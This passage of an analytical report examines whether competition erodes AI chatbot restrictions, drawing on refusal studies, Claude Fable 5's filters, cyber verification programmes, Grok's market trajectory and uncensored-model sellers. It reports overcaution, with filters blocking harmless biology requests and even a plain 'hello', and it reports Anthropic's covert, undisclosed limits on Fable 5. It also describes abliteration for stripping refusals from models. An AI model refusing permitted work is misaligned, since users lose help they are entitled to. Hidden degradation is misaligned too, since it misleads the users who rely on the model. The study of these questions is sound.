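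The total loss from refusals depends on how often a model refuses and how much each refusal lowers the continuation rate. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo refused in about 16% of its risky conversations, and a refusal lowered the continuation rate by 13.4 points, so refusals lowered the rate across all risky conversations by about 2.2 points. If the model had refused in only 2% of them, with the same effect per refusal, the loss would have been less than 0.3 points. A provider can therefore lose fewer users by refusing less often or by making each refusal less off-putting.

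Refusals appear to hurt providers much more when users can compare them with another model's answer. According to Kireyev, Stefan Pasch's *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025) used about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a request to two models and vote for the better answer. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons, against 36% for other replies. (The second figure is presumably below half because voters can call a tie.) The 28-point gap is good evidence that people dislike refusals, but a poor guide to how many would switch products. Ordinary users see only the refusal unless they try the same question elsewhere, and switching can mean buying a new subscription and losing saved conversations.

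### Whether the manner of refusing matters

Some of the dislike may come from how models refuse. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States rate 3,840 chatbot replies. Participants read a neutral request, such as one for classic jokes, and imagined a given motive for it, such as compiling a coffee-table book or finding jokes to offend people with. The reply was a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer of something safer, a vague partial answer or a full answer.

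In a study where participants played users with assigned motives, partial answers cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. Full answers still did best, even when the assigned motive was malicious. Reactions depended mostly on whether the reply matched what participants expected, and motive made very little difference overall. However, the participants were role-playing and had no real need for the answers.

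Zheng and colleagues also found that nine widely used models rarely gave partial answers. Reward models, which score replies during training, often ranked partial answers below every other kind of refusal. Training may therefore be discouraging the kind of refusal that users mind least.

The researchers defined a partial answer as a deliberately vague one with no indication that anything was left out. This is a limitation because participants judged the answer on the spot, before they could act on it and discover the gap.

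Explaining a refusal avoids that problem, and it helps as long as refusals are rare. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 replies each and asked them to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5. When two of the 18 were refusals, a short explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When four were refusals, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been due to chance. People who saw no refusals gave an average of 3.38, so even with two refusals the explanation closed only about a third of the gap.

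In these refusals, the system said that it had found too little information or conflicting information. The refusals weren't about safety, and the explanation didn't blame the user. Users might react worse to being told that a request is unethical than to getting no explanation. The same participants were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, although they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. A developer would therefore get higher satisfaction scores by letting its model give unsupported answers instead of refusing.

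Kireyev's logs provide a rough check on behaviour. For the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals were associated with a loss of 16.6 points and long ones with a loss of 9.6, about 40% less. Refusal length was not randomly assigned, however, and the model may have written longer refusals to different kinds of request. If all three studies are roughly right, better wording could recover between a third and a little over half of the loss from a blunt refusal. The rest comes from users not getting the answer, which better wording can't fix.

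Developers have not simply made refusals gentler. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models, which declined 77% of the time. The models gave an ethical reason in 70% of those refusals and no reason in 23%. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in only 0% to 4%. But 39% of refusals across the 16 models included help with something safer. The study didn't ask users what they thought, but a company trying only to keep them happy probably wouldn't give ethical reasons so often.

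Giving a partial answer and telling the user what was left out looks like the better design. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a request for code that exploits a published software flaw. The standard model may decline to write the exploit but offer a scanner that checks whether a system has the flaw. The user gets something useful and knows what is missing, and OpenAI hasn't relaxed its rule about exploits.

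### The complaints about Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic drew objections for weakening Fable 5's help with frontier AI development without telling users. It had expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the objections began within hours and that some came from safety experts who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the limits "secret sabotage" and said they strengthened the case that safety talk was a cover for monopoly.

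The day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible. In a statement quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company said that flagged requests would go to the older Opus 4.8, with a notice each time. It said it had originally hidden the limits because users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so a visible one has to be sturdier and takes longer to build, while a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. Anthropic warned that users might now see more false positives. The restriction therefore survived the outcry, and may have become broader for a while as a result.

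A more ordinary complaint was that Fable's filters blocked harmless work. *It blocked us at 'hello'* describes a bug report about a session in which the user had typed only "hello", and an immunologist's complaint that the word "cancer" set off the biology filter. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the company Vals AI. It also refused about 35% of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. So although the filters intervened in under 5% of sessions overall, they made the model nearly unusable for biologists.

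Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) said the company had deliberately blocked almost all biology because narrower filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic had since rewritten the rules for what the filter should catch, consulted experts and retrained the filter. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. Fable would now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology. It would still pass requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, which left Fable unusable for professional drug development.

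Anthropic could use such clumsy filters partly because a blocked request still got an answer. Mowshowitz argued that without the filtered Fable, people would have been using Opus all the time, not an unfiltered Fable.

The earlier calculation about jailbreakers can show how much this matters. Replace j, the jailbreak's success rate, with f, the value of the weaker model's answer compared with the best model's. With q again the share of requests blocked and k the value of a permissive rival's answers, a customer facing equal prices does better to stay when

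q < (1 − k) ÷ (1 − f).

With flat refusals, a customer has reason to switch to a rival that is 90% as good once 10% of requests are refused. If a weaker model that is 80% as good as the best one answers those requests instead, the threshold rises to 50%. If the weaker model is at least as good as the rival, the customer never has a reason to leave. Fable costs more than Opus, however, so the biologist who was sent back to Opus all day should have bought Opus. The arrangement works for a company that owns a good second-best model, which a smaller developer may not have.

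### Letting verified professionals through

A penetration tester, hired by a company to break into its own systems, can type the same request as a criminal. Even better filters can't distinguish between them, so OpenAI and Anthropic have started checking who the user is.

In May 2026 OpenAI described three levels of access. The standard GPT-5.5 had the usual safeguards. Verified cybersecurity defenders got fewer refusals for work such as analysing malware, and a smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for tasks such as authorised break-ins to computer systems. OpenAI said it had trained the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, not to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. As with Fable and Mythos, the main attraction was fewer restrictions, but OpenAI chose which customers could have them.

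In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's expanding programme with Anthropic's decision to give an early version of Mythos to only about 40 organisations. Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, it promised wider access, and by October its *Cyber Verification Program* had three tiers.

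| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Users allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations with paid accounts | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-ins, writing exploits | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Testing power grids and flight systems | 25 |

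No tier permits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data. Individual applicants need government-issued photo ID. Anthropic generally keeps members' data to monitor for misuse, and it can withdraw access at any time.

These programmes compete directly with uncensored models for security work. An independent researcher who might have settled for a weaker model that never refuses can now apply for Mythos and expect a decision in about two days. Anthropic says reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than the planned two weeks because of high demand, though it hasn't said how many have applied. The delay is a rare direct sign that paying customers want fewer restrictions, and these applicants were willing to identify themselves to get them.

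Verification won't help everyone who is frustrated by refusals. A security company can't yet use the programme to build a product that its own customers can prompt directly. Developers who don't want to explain themselves to a supplier may still prefer an abliterated model. There is also no credential for people who want to write erotica or who object to a company's rules on principle.

### Counting refusals of harmless and harmful requests separately

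If competition is weakening restrictions, models should answer harmful requests more often over time. If developers are only making restrictions more precise, models should refuse harmless requests less often but harmful ones just as often. An overall refusal rate can't distinguish between these explanations. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* found that newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused slightly more often, but those 2026 results could fit either explanation.

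Better evidence comes from two studies. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave three versions of Claude Opus the same 141 biology prompts. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues repeatedly asked models to copy out Wikipedia passages on subjects such as gun policy. Anthropic also publishes results for its own models.

| Comparison | Source | Refusals of harmless requests | Harmful or dual-use requests |
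|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, biology | *RefusalBench* | Rose from 32.9% to 76.6% | Refusals stayed at 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 5, security-related coding | Anthropic | Rose | Refusals became much more reliable |
| Claude Fable 5 at launch to Fable 5.1 | *System Card* | Filters blocked fewer by mistake | Underlying model handled single requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models |
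| GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, social issues | Dai and colleagues | Fell on almost all topics | Not tested |

The results are mixed. Opus 4.7 was plainly worse for biologists, with no measured gain in safety, because Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt in the test. Each model refused only between 1.2% and 3.9% of the Wikipedia passages. Refusals generally declined, but GPT-4.1 began refusing more material about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing material about abortion pills in September. OpenAI had announced neither change.

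Timing probably explains part of the confusion. Anthropic tightened its biology restrictions as its models became more capable, then relaxed the filter on Fable 5 once it had a better one. Restrictions therefore appear to grow if measured from Opus 4.6 to Fable's launch, but to shrink if measured from the launch to August.

Developers don't seem to face a fixed tradeoff between refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they did each, though a sample this small can't rule out a moderate correlation in either direction. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 reliably handled harmful requests safely while having one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. If a company can reduce refusals of harmless requests this way, it can remove much of what annoys customers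 without lifting its restrictions on harmful ones.

### Erosion or precision

Neither the biology update nor the change to the hidden safeguards counts as erosion, because both removed a source of complaints without allowing any prohibited use. Anthropic retrained the biology filter to keep blocking harmful and dual-use research, and the hidden safeguards still apply.

Cybersecurity is a less clear case. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 says that anyone may now use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, as they already could with Opus 5. This appears to loosen a constraint, since attackers look for vulnerabilities too. But in the same release, Anthropic widened the safety margin around other security requests because the model had become better at hacking. Vetted users can also do work that the companies used to block for everyone, such as writing exploits, though the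 companies can identify these users and cut them off. How much protection is lost depends on how many criminals pass the checks, and neither company has published a figure.

The somewhat worse handling of harmful requests in the model behind Fable 5.1 fits erosion best. But it is a small change in one release, and Anthropic found that the safety instructions it adds in its own chatbot improved the model's handling of these requests. A similar decline over several releases, at more than one company, would be much stronger evidence of erosion.

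For now, the evidence suggests that providers respond by making their refusals more precise, at least for the dangerous uses they watch most closely. It doesn't establish that competition is the cause. Anthropic responded to public criticism within a day and to blocked biologists within two months, but no published figures show that it was losing customers in either case.

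## How companies that sell fewer restrictions have fared

Some companies have marketed their AI models as less restricted. If buyers prefer such models, these companies should have gained customers, kept them and made money from them.

The largest company selling fewer restrictions is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX bought in February 2026. Its chatbot, Grok, has a "Spicy" image-generation mode, an "Unhinged" voice mode and an anime companion that will join in sexual fantasies. In its filing for a stock market listing, quoted in PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*, SpaceX says such modes give "more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent outputs". Grok still refuses some requests, and xAI has changed its limits several times, but it is the closest thing to a test of permissiveness at the scale of the leading chatbots.

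### Grok's rise and decline

In January 2025, 1.6% of Americans who used a chatbot app on a given day used Grok. A year later 15.2% did, and only ChatGPT and Gemini had larger shares. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reported these figures from the analytics firm Apptopia. If every other app counts as restricted, the odds of restricted use to Grok use fell from 61.5:1 to about 5.6:1 in four quarters. They shrank by about 45% a quarter, so s in the growth formula used earlier was about 0.45. Extending that trend would have put Grok level with all its rivals combined by about October 2026.

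Grok stopped growing after February. Its daily US users fell by 28.2% between April and June, according to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), and its share fell to 8.7%. Part of the drop in share came from Apptopia starting to count Meta AI, which lowered every other app's share. Without Meta AI, which had about 15% in June, Grok's share would have been about 10.2%, still a third less than in January. On that basis, the odds against Grok rose from about 5.6 to 1 to 8.8 to 1 in five months, or by roughly 31% a quarter, so s was about −0.31.

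Grok's daily US users rose 1.9% in August, their first monthly increase since February. In December, International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) described Grok as having stalled after a strong start.

Other measures also show declines, but of very different sizes. Grok's worldwide downloads fell nearly 60%, from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to AppMagic figures that Social Media Today took from the Wall Street Journal. But Sensor Tower, cited by Barchart, found that Grok's monthly users were down only 5% on the previous quarter. Downloads count new users, so they can fall sharply while existing users stay. The monthly count can also hide a drop in use, because it still includes someone who used to open the app every day and now opens it once a month.

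*Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Financial Express, also cites Apptopia but puts Grok's January share at 17.8%. The shares it lists for Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini add up to 100%, so this figure seems to leave out every other app, which would explain the difference.

App figures also miss people who use Grok on the web or inside X, Musk's social network. SpaceX reported in its filing that Grok had about 117 million monthly users in total in March. In a February survey for Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 8% of US adults said they ever used Grok, compared with 44% for ChatGPT and 6% for Claude.

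### Few of its users pay

Recon Analytics surveyed 260,000 Americans and found that 0.174% paid for Grok in the second quarter of 2026, while more than 6% paid for ChatGPT, according to Republic World's *Musk's Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead*. The article described the number of paying Grok users as stagnant, although the app had gained many users over the previous year.

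Combined with Pew's survey, this suggests that about 2% of Americans who use Grok pay for it, compared with about 14% of those who use ChatGPT. These percentages are rough because the two surveys asked different questions, but differences in wording could not explain so wide a gap.

The survey may miss people who pay for Grok indirectly, because some X subscriptions include better access to it. According to Social Media Today, SpaceX's filing listed 1.9 million subscribers to Grok's own plans and 4.4 million to X's. The filing also reported that subscription revenue from X and Grok grew by $365 million in 2025. That growth is hard to reconcile with stagnant paid use unless it came mostly from other countries, X's subscriptions or more expensive plans.

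Grok's 1.9 million subscribers would bring in about $680 million a year at $30 a month, which one subscriber gave as the standard price. The true figure could be well above or below that, since xAI also sells a cheaper plan and one at $300 a month, and offers discounts. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns Grok, $15 billion a year to use its data centres, roughly 20 times the estimated revenue from Grok's subscribers.

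SpaceX's AI revenue is a poor guide to demand for Grok. It reached $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times the previous quarter's. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the growth largely to leased computing capacity and the purchase of Cursor, which makes a coding tool.

People used Grok to make sexualised pictures of others without their consent, and after the January peak X restricted some of its functions to paying users. If many of the people who downloaded the app in January had badly wanted those functions, some would have subscribed. The tiny paying share in the second quarter suggests that few subscribed, or that those who did had already cancelled.

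YipitData's *32.5% of SuperGrok Payers With Another Paid AI* used emailed receipts from an American panel to track whether subscribers stayed. It covered 3,244 people who had paid for SuperGrok, Grok's main plan, between August 2025 and February 2026. Among those who paid only for Grok, 25.9% had another Grok receipt between mid-June and mid-August, compared with 32.5% of those who also paid for ChatGPT, Claude or Perplexity.

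Neither percentage is a reliable retention rate, because the panel doesn't capture every receipt and a person with an annual plan might not receive one in those two months. The difference between the groups is more trustworthy, and it counts against the view that people subscribe to Grok to escape the restrictions on other chatbots. If they did, people who paid only for Grok should have been more likely to keep paying than people with two subscriptions, but they were less likely. Perhaps people who buy two subscriptions are keener on AI or have more money.

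YipitData also found that 52.7% of SuperGrok's paying customers paid for another of these products. Those customers bought Grok in addition to a more restricted product, so the seller of that product kept its revenue from them.

Businesses have shown little interest in Grok. Republic World cites an Enterprise Technology Research study in which 7% of companies were using it. This fits the argument that business customers prefer restricted models, but companies mostly want help with code and email and may have judged other products better at both.

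### What drove the rise

Permissiveness brought in some users. Daily downloads of the Grok app rose from around 500,000 in late December 2025 to nearly a million in early January, as news broke that Grok would undress people, including minors, in photographs on request. The app's share of daily US app users rose from 12.0% to 15.2% over the same period.

But most of Grok's growth came before the scandal. *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026) gives its December share as 12%, so more than three-quarters of the year's rise had already happened. The news coverage also publicized Grok, and some of the people who downloaded it in January may have been curious about the scandal without wanting to make undressed images of anyone.

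Grok was also permissive before January, so looser rules may have contributed to its earlier growth, but their effect is hard to separate from other causes. In July 2025, for example, use of Grok on phones rose by nearly 40%, according to a16z, the venture capital firm that had also given Hartford a grant. xAI had released a much better model, Grok 4, on 9 July and its companion avatars, one of them with sexual options, on 14 July, so a monthly figure can't separate the effects of the two launches.

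Kantrowitz points out that 82% of Grok's weekly users were men and that xAI built features to attract them. That proportion is weak evidence of demand for sexual content, because Claude's users were 77.8% male even though it has no anime companion. ChatGPT's users were evenly split.

Nate Elliott, an analyst at Emarketer, suspected that promotion on X was the biggest reason for Grok's growth. X, which had about 550 million users in March 2026, puts Grok in its navigation bar. Grok's share in February was over 15% in the United States, where X has many users, and about 6% worldwide, which fits this explanation. But a large parent company isn't enough by itself. Microsoft's consumer Copilot app lost 84% of its daily US users between March and July 2026, even though Microsoft could promote it widely.

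Grok's link to X also explains its rise much better than its decline. When Grok was losing users, it was still built into X, which had grown from 520 million users in December to 550 million in March.

Better models probably helped as well. Grok 4.6, released on 12 August 2026, is a cleaner test of this than Grok 4 because xAI marketed it for long-running agents and interactive work and released no new companion the same week. Apptopia found that US downloads rose 16.6% that month to 1.9 million, the first increase since January. The number of daily users hardly changed, so a good new model seems to have stopped the decline without reversing it.

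According to Apptopia, Grok's churn rate (the share of users who stop using an app) was about 36% in February, the same as Claude's and seven percentage points lower than in August 2025. This suggests that novelty wasn't Grok's main attraction, since people drawn by novelty should have left soon after arriving. The difficulty may have been getting people to start using Grok. Morning Consult's *Grok's Awareness Is Rising Fast, But Conversion Is Not* found that awareness of Grok had risen by 7.5 percentage points between two rounds of its polling, but active use by only 1.5.

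X and better models probably account for most of the growth up to December, and permissiveness probably accounts for much of the January peak. Nothing published so far separates their effects more exactly.

### Whether tighter limits caused the decline

The simplest explanation for Grok's decline is that people came for its permissive features and left when xAI restricted those features. Under pressure from governments and investigators, X stopped Grok's X account from making near-nude pictures of real people, though Reuters found in February that the separate Grok chatbot would still make them. Downloads fell by more than half over the next few months, which is consistent with this explanation.

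Downloads usually fall after a peak, though, whatever caused it. Claude's US downloads in August were 57% below their March high, almost the same drop as Grok's, even though Anthropic hadn't withdrawn any comparable feature.

Daily use is better evidence, and it gives the explanation some support. Grok's daily US users fell steeply between April and June, and several subscribers complained in April and May that the limits had become much tighter. Other chatbots did not lose users nearly as fast. Daily use of the leading US apps, excluding Copilot, fell by 13.9% between May and August, while Grok's fell about twice as much in less time.

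The kind of user who left Grok suggests a cause other than the new limits. As Grok's total fell, the share of its users whom Apptopia classes as high-frequency rose to 57%, so casual users were leaving. People who resented the limits enough to quit would more likely have been heavy users. Casual users leave every chatbot quickly. Apptopia reported in May that about half of occasional users of AI apps dropped out in any given month, while almost none of the heaviest users did.

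Tighter limits probably explain some of the decline, but a good deal of it looks like the ordinary loss of people who never used Grok much.

xAI's decision to limit Grok counts against the view that competition removes restrictions, however much the limits affected Grok's popularity. The most prominent permissive company became stricter when it was most popular, and lost some users as a result, whereas that view would lead us to expect strict companies to copy permissive ones. Legal risk seems to have been part of the reason for the change. According to the OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), SpaceX reserved more than $500 million for possible litigation losses. In the break-even condition described earlier, a legal cost of that size would cancel most of a year's income from Grok's subscribers if they all paid $30 a month.

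### The people who mind most

Some of Grok's customers were furious about the new limits. For *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*, Novak (2026) obtained 153 of the 873 complaints mentioning Grok on file with the US Federal Trade Commission. Many were about cancelling a subscription or receiving less use than promised. Others came from people who thought they had bought a permissive product, which had since become more restricted.

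A Minnesota customer in their forties bought a discounted Grok subscription to make videos. One day in May, Grok blocked nearly every request. The customer retried pictures and prompts that had worked in earlier weeks, and Grok blocked them every time. In a complaint, the customer called this a "bait and switch" and described a Reddit forum full of people with the same grievance.

A New Jersey user in their twenties had been writing fiction with Grok since December. By May, Grok was refusing to write scenes about a kidnapping or a character stealing a college fund, and was lecturing the user about morality. A Texan wanted to make explicit deepfakes with no limits and said they never wanted to abuse anything.

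The New Jersey complaint sounds like it is about over-refusal, which a strict company could fix without giving up any protection. The Texan was asking for the same thing that had caused the scandal. A total count of complaints about "censorship" would include both kinds.

Novak couldn't verify the complaints because the agency had removed the names. There were also only 873, and not all came from subscribers angry about limits. Even if they had, that would be about one in every 2,200 people on Grok's own plans. Most annoyed customers never write to a federal agency, so the complaints are better evidence of how strongly some people feel than of how many feel that way.

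The time people spend in the app also suggests that Grok has a devoted minority of users. In August, the tenth of Grok users who spent the most time in the app spent longer there than the top tenth of Claude, ChatGPT, Perplexity or Meta AI users spent in theirs. Grok users who downloaded ChatGPT or Claude spent more time in Grok over the next 30 days than they had before.

Grok's users have become less devoted to it. The time its heaviest users spent in the app fell for three months in a row up to August. Across all users, time per person fell by 13.5% in August alone, while it rose by 6.8% for the other chatbots Apptopia tracks. The share of Grok's users who also use Claude rose by 171% between the start of the year and May, to 11.1%, according to Apptopia.

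A subscriber who generates videos all evening for a flat fee may cost xAI more in computing than the subscription brings in, which would explain why xAI reduced the number of videos a subscriber could make. According to SpaceX's filing, xAI, including X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025. Most of that loss surely came from spending on data centres and training, but it leaves little room to subsidise heavy users.

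### Claude's growth over the same period

Anthropic sells Claude as the more careful product, and Claude grew faster than Grok ever did. Claude's share of daily US app users rose from 1.3% to 16.6% in seven months. Grok's share had taken a year to rise by slightly less.

| Month | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 1.6% | – |
| December 2025 | 12.0% | 1.3% |
| January 2026 | 15.2% | 1.5% |
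| February 2026 | over 15% | nearly 4% |
| April 2026 | – | 13.1% |
| May 2026 | 10.6%* | about 17% |
| June 2026 | 8.7%* | – |
| July 2026 | – | 16.6%* |
| August 2026 | – | 14.4%* |

Figures marked with an asterisk come from briefs in which Apptopia counted Meta AI, so they are not strictly comparable with the rest. The August drop in Claude's share is probably exaggerated. Claude's daily users fell by 7.0% that month, while the whole group of apps lost 3.9%, which would have reduced Claude's share from 16.6% to about 16.1%. Most of the rest of the drop presumably comes from a change in how Apptopia calculated the shares.

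Claude's share of visits to chatbot websites worldwide also rose, from under 2% to 11.7% in the year to October 2026. In the United States it reached 14.8%, close behind Gemini. Sensor Tower estimated that Claude had 245 million monthly users, according to The American Bazaar, about twice the number SpaceX reported for Grok in March. Sensor Tower and SpaceX counted users differently, and estimates for Claude vary widely.

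Apptopia attributes Claude's early growth mostly to product improvements and to advertising that got people to install the app, and less to publicity around Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, so the figures don't show that buyers prefer restrictions. People may have chosen Claude for its coding or writing and put up with the refusals, and Anthropic might have grown even faster with looser rules. Nobody can know without a version of Claude that differs only in its restrictions and is open to everyone, and Mythos isn't open to everyone.

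Claude's refusals may also have done little harm to its business because many of its users had another chatbot. In May, 65.8% of the people who used Claude's app also used ChatGPT's. Many of them probably opened ChatGPT only now and then, but a person with both apps can ask one a question that the other refused, and keep using both.

Fable 5's clumsy filters probably don't explain Claude's summer decline. Claude's daily US users peaked in June, the month Anthropic released the model, and were 12.4% lower by August. That decline was no worse than the 13.9% that the leading apps other than Copilot lost between May and August. The filters also mostly affected biologists and security workers, who can't have made up much of the audience for a phone app.

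For most of 2026, the stricter of these two chatbots gained users while the looser one lost them. This rules out the simplest version of the argument that competition removes restrictions, in which a chatbot that refuses more than its rivals always loses users to them.

### OpenAI's attempt to follow

OpenAI came close to copying xAI, its permissive rival. In August 2025, a month after xAI launched its companions, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer that some features would "really juice growth or revenue" but conflict with the company's long-term goals. He was proud that OpenAI had not put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT, though he admitted he had been tempted. By October he had announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults.

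Altman presented the change as a matter of freedom for adults. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that he compared it to film age ratings and said OpenAI would still forbid content that harmed others. The investor Mark Cuban replied that the plan would hurt OpenAI's business, because parents wouldn't trust its age checks and would keep their children off ChatGPT.

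OpenAI first planned to release the adult mode in December 2025, then moved it to the first quarter of 2026. In March it shelved the feature without setting a new date. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, gives several reasons, some of which would be easier to overcome than others.

One problem was technical. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual material, and getting them to produce it reliably was difficult. When engineers trained them on sexual content, the models also wrote scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. Makers of uncensored models don't have this problem because they don't mind what else their models produce, which makes their job easier than lifting one restriction while keeping related ones.

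Age checks were another obstacle. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages from their behaviour, but in its tests the system was wrong about 10% of the time. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in late February, so at that rate the system would misjudge some 90 million people. Many would be adults inconvenienced by being treated as children, but a good number could be children given access to pornography.

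People whose support OpenAI needed also objected. Its wellbeing advisers feared that users would form unhealthy attachments, and the company already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths. Some employees couldn't see how the work served OpenAI's mission. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for what they considered a "relatively small upside".

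The investors' objection bears most directly on competition. They had money at stake, and although Grok's share of US app users had just passed 15%, they still didn't think erotica would earn enough. This illustrates the break-even condition for a company with a valuable name and large business customers to lose. OpenAI could leave the market for AI erotica to the smaller companies that already served it.

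The episode also gives some support to the view that competition erodes restrictions. OpenAI announced that it would remove a restriction about two months after expressing pride in it, while Grok, a less restricted rival, was growing quickly. Nobody outside the company can say how much Grok influenced the decision. But several of the obstacles to releasing the feature were practical, and better age checks and a more controllable model would remove two of OpenAI's reasons for waiting. The company also said it would study the effects of erotic chats before deciding on a product. Kantrowitz expected that once AI companies had to report to shareholders every quarter, they would find it harder to hold back sexual features if that meant missing their targets.

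### The specialists

Smaller companies can depend on permissiveness in a way that xAI and OpenAI can't, because it is the only reason many of their customers come. Venice.ai is one of the more developed of these companies. According to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* by 10a Labs, it sells access to 144 models for text, images, video and audio, some of them uncensored and others mainstream products such as GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini.

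Venice's general uncensored model costs $0.20 per million input tokens, and its uncensored roleplay model costs $0.50. Venice also sells two models for sexual images and a model altered with Heretic, the free abliteration tool. Both token prices are low. On OpenRouter in 2025, customers paid about $0.39 per million tokens for DeepSeek V3, though that figure includes output, which usually costs more. These prices don't suggest that Venice can charge much extra for removing refusals.

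Venice commissioned a model from Hartford, the maker of Dolphin, who modified a small Mistral model to remove its refusals. Venice reported that the result refused 2.2% of requests in its test. Other people have since published 73 compressed or converted copies on Hugging Face, where anyone can download them for free. Venice paid for the model but can't stop its customers from running it at home, so it can charge them only for convenience.

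Venice's catalogue also shows the limits of permissiveness as a business. Venice offers Claude and GPT-5.4 alongside its uncensored models, evidently because it expects the same customers to want a stronger model for some tasks. Muah.AI apparently expected this too when it put GPT-4o in its more expensive plans. When customers choose one of these stronger models, some of the money presumably goes to a company that restricts its models.

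Abliteration, a Palo Alto company founded in 2025, targets programmers and security workers. In late August 2026 it launched a large model, which it promotes as doing offensive security work that other models refuse. Wright (2026) reported in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that it is an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai had released earlier that month. The company used abliteration, the technique it is named after, and says this left the model's other abilities unchanged. Young's tests suggest that careful edits can come close to that, though Young tested much smaller models.

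Even this company, whose slogan is that its AI "doesn't say no", keeps some restrictions. A spokesperson told Wright that its models won't write sexual material about children or text about self-harm, and they can't make images or video.

Without reliable sales figures, this evidence can't show whether either business is succeeding or failing. The evidence on Venice consists of prices, models and copies, and a launch announcement doesn't reveal how many customers Abliteration has. Venice's service or the model it commissioned appears in 77 GitHub projects, which suggests interest among programmers but doesn't indicate revenue. The companies' existence shows only that somebody thinks the market is worth entering, and entering is cheap when another company has paid to train the model.

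Wright thinks Abliteration is targeting developers who were annoyed by the safeguards on Fable 5. That group may be shrinking, now that Anthropic has narrowed its filters and verified security workers face fewer refusals. The verification programmes still exclude companies whose customers need to prompt the model directly, and those companies could be valuable customers for a small seller. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor who called the launch a "nightmare scenario", expects other companies to start similar businesses.

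## How law, payment firms and hosting sites limit supply

xAI tightened Grok's limits while governments were investigating it, so the change is poor evidence of what its customers wanted. The break-even condition used earlier can separate the two explanations. If dropping a restriction would lose a company more business revenue than it gained from consumers, the restriction survives without any law. If only L, the expected legal cost, tips the balance, it survives only where somebody can make the company pay.

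An anonymous foreign website has much less to lose from enforcement than a famous company does, so enforcement will tend to push the supply of less restricted models towards sellers who are hard to find.

### What governments did about Grok

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 sexual images of children that people made with Grok and shared on X in late 2025 and early 2026. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025.

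Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January and restored access within weeks, after X promised new safeguards. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later, X said it had acted to stop people using the Grok account on its site to create intimate images (Ofcom, 2026).

The formal cases have moved much more slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, lists the case as open with no provisional finding. Ofcom had set aside its questions about children's access to pornography because X had fixed a gap in its age checks, and it was concentrating on illegal content. If Ofcom thinks X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before making a final decision.

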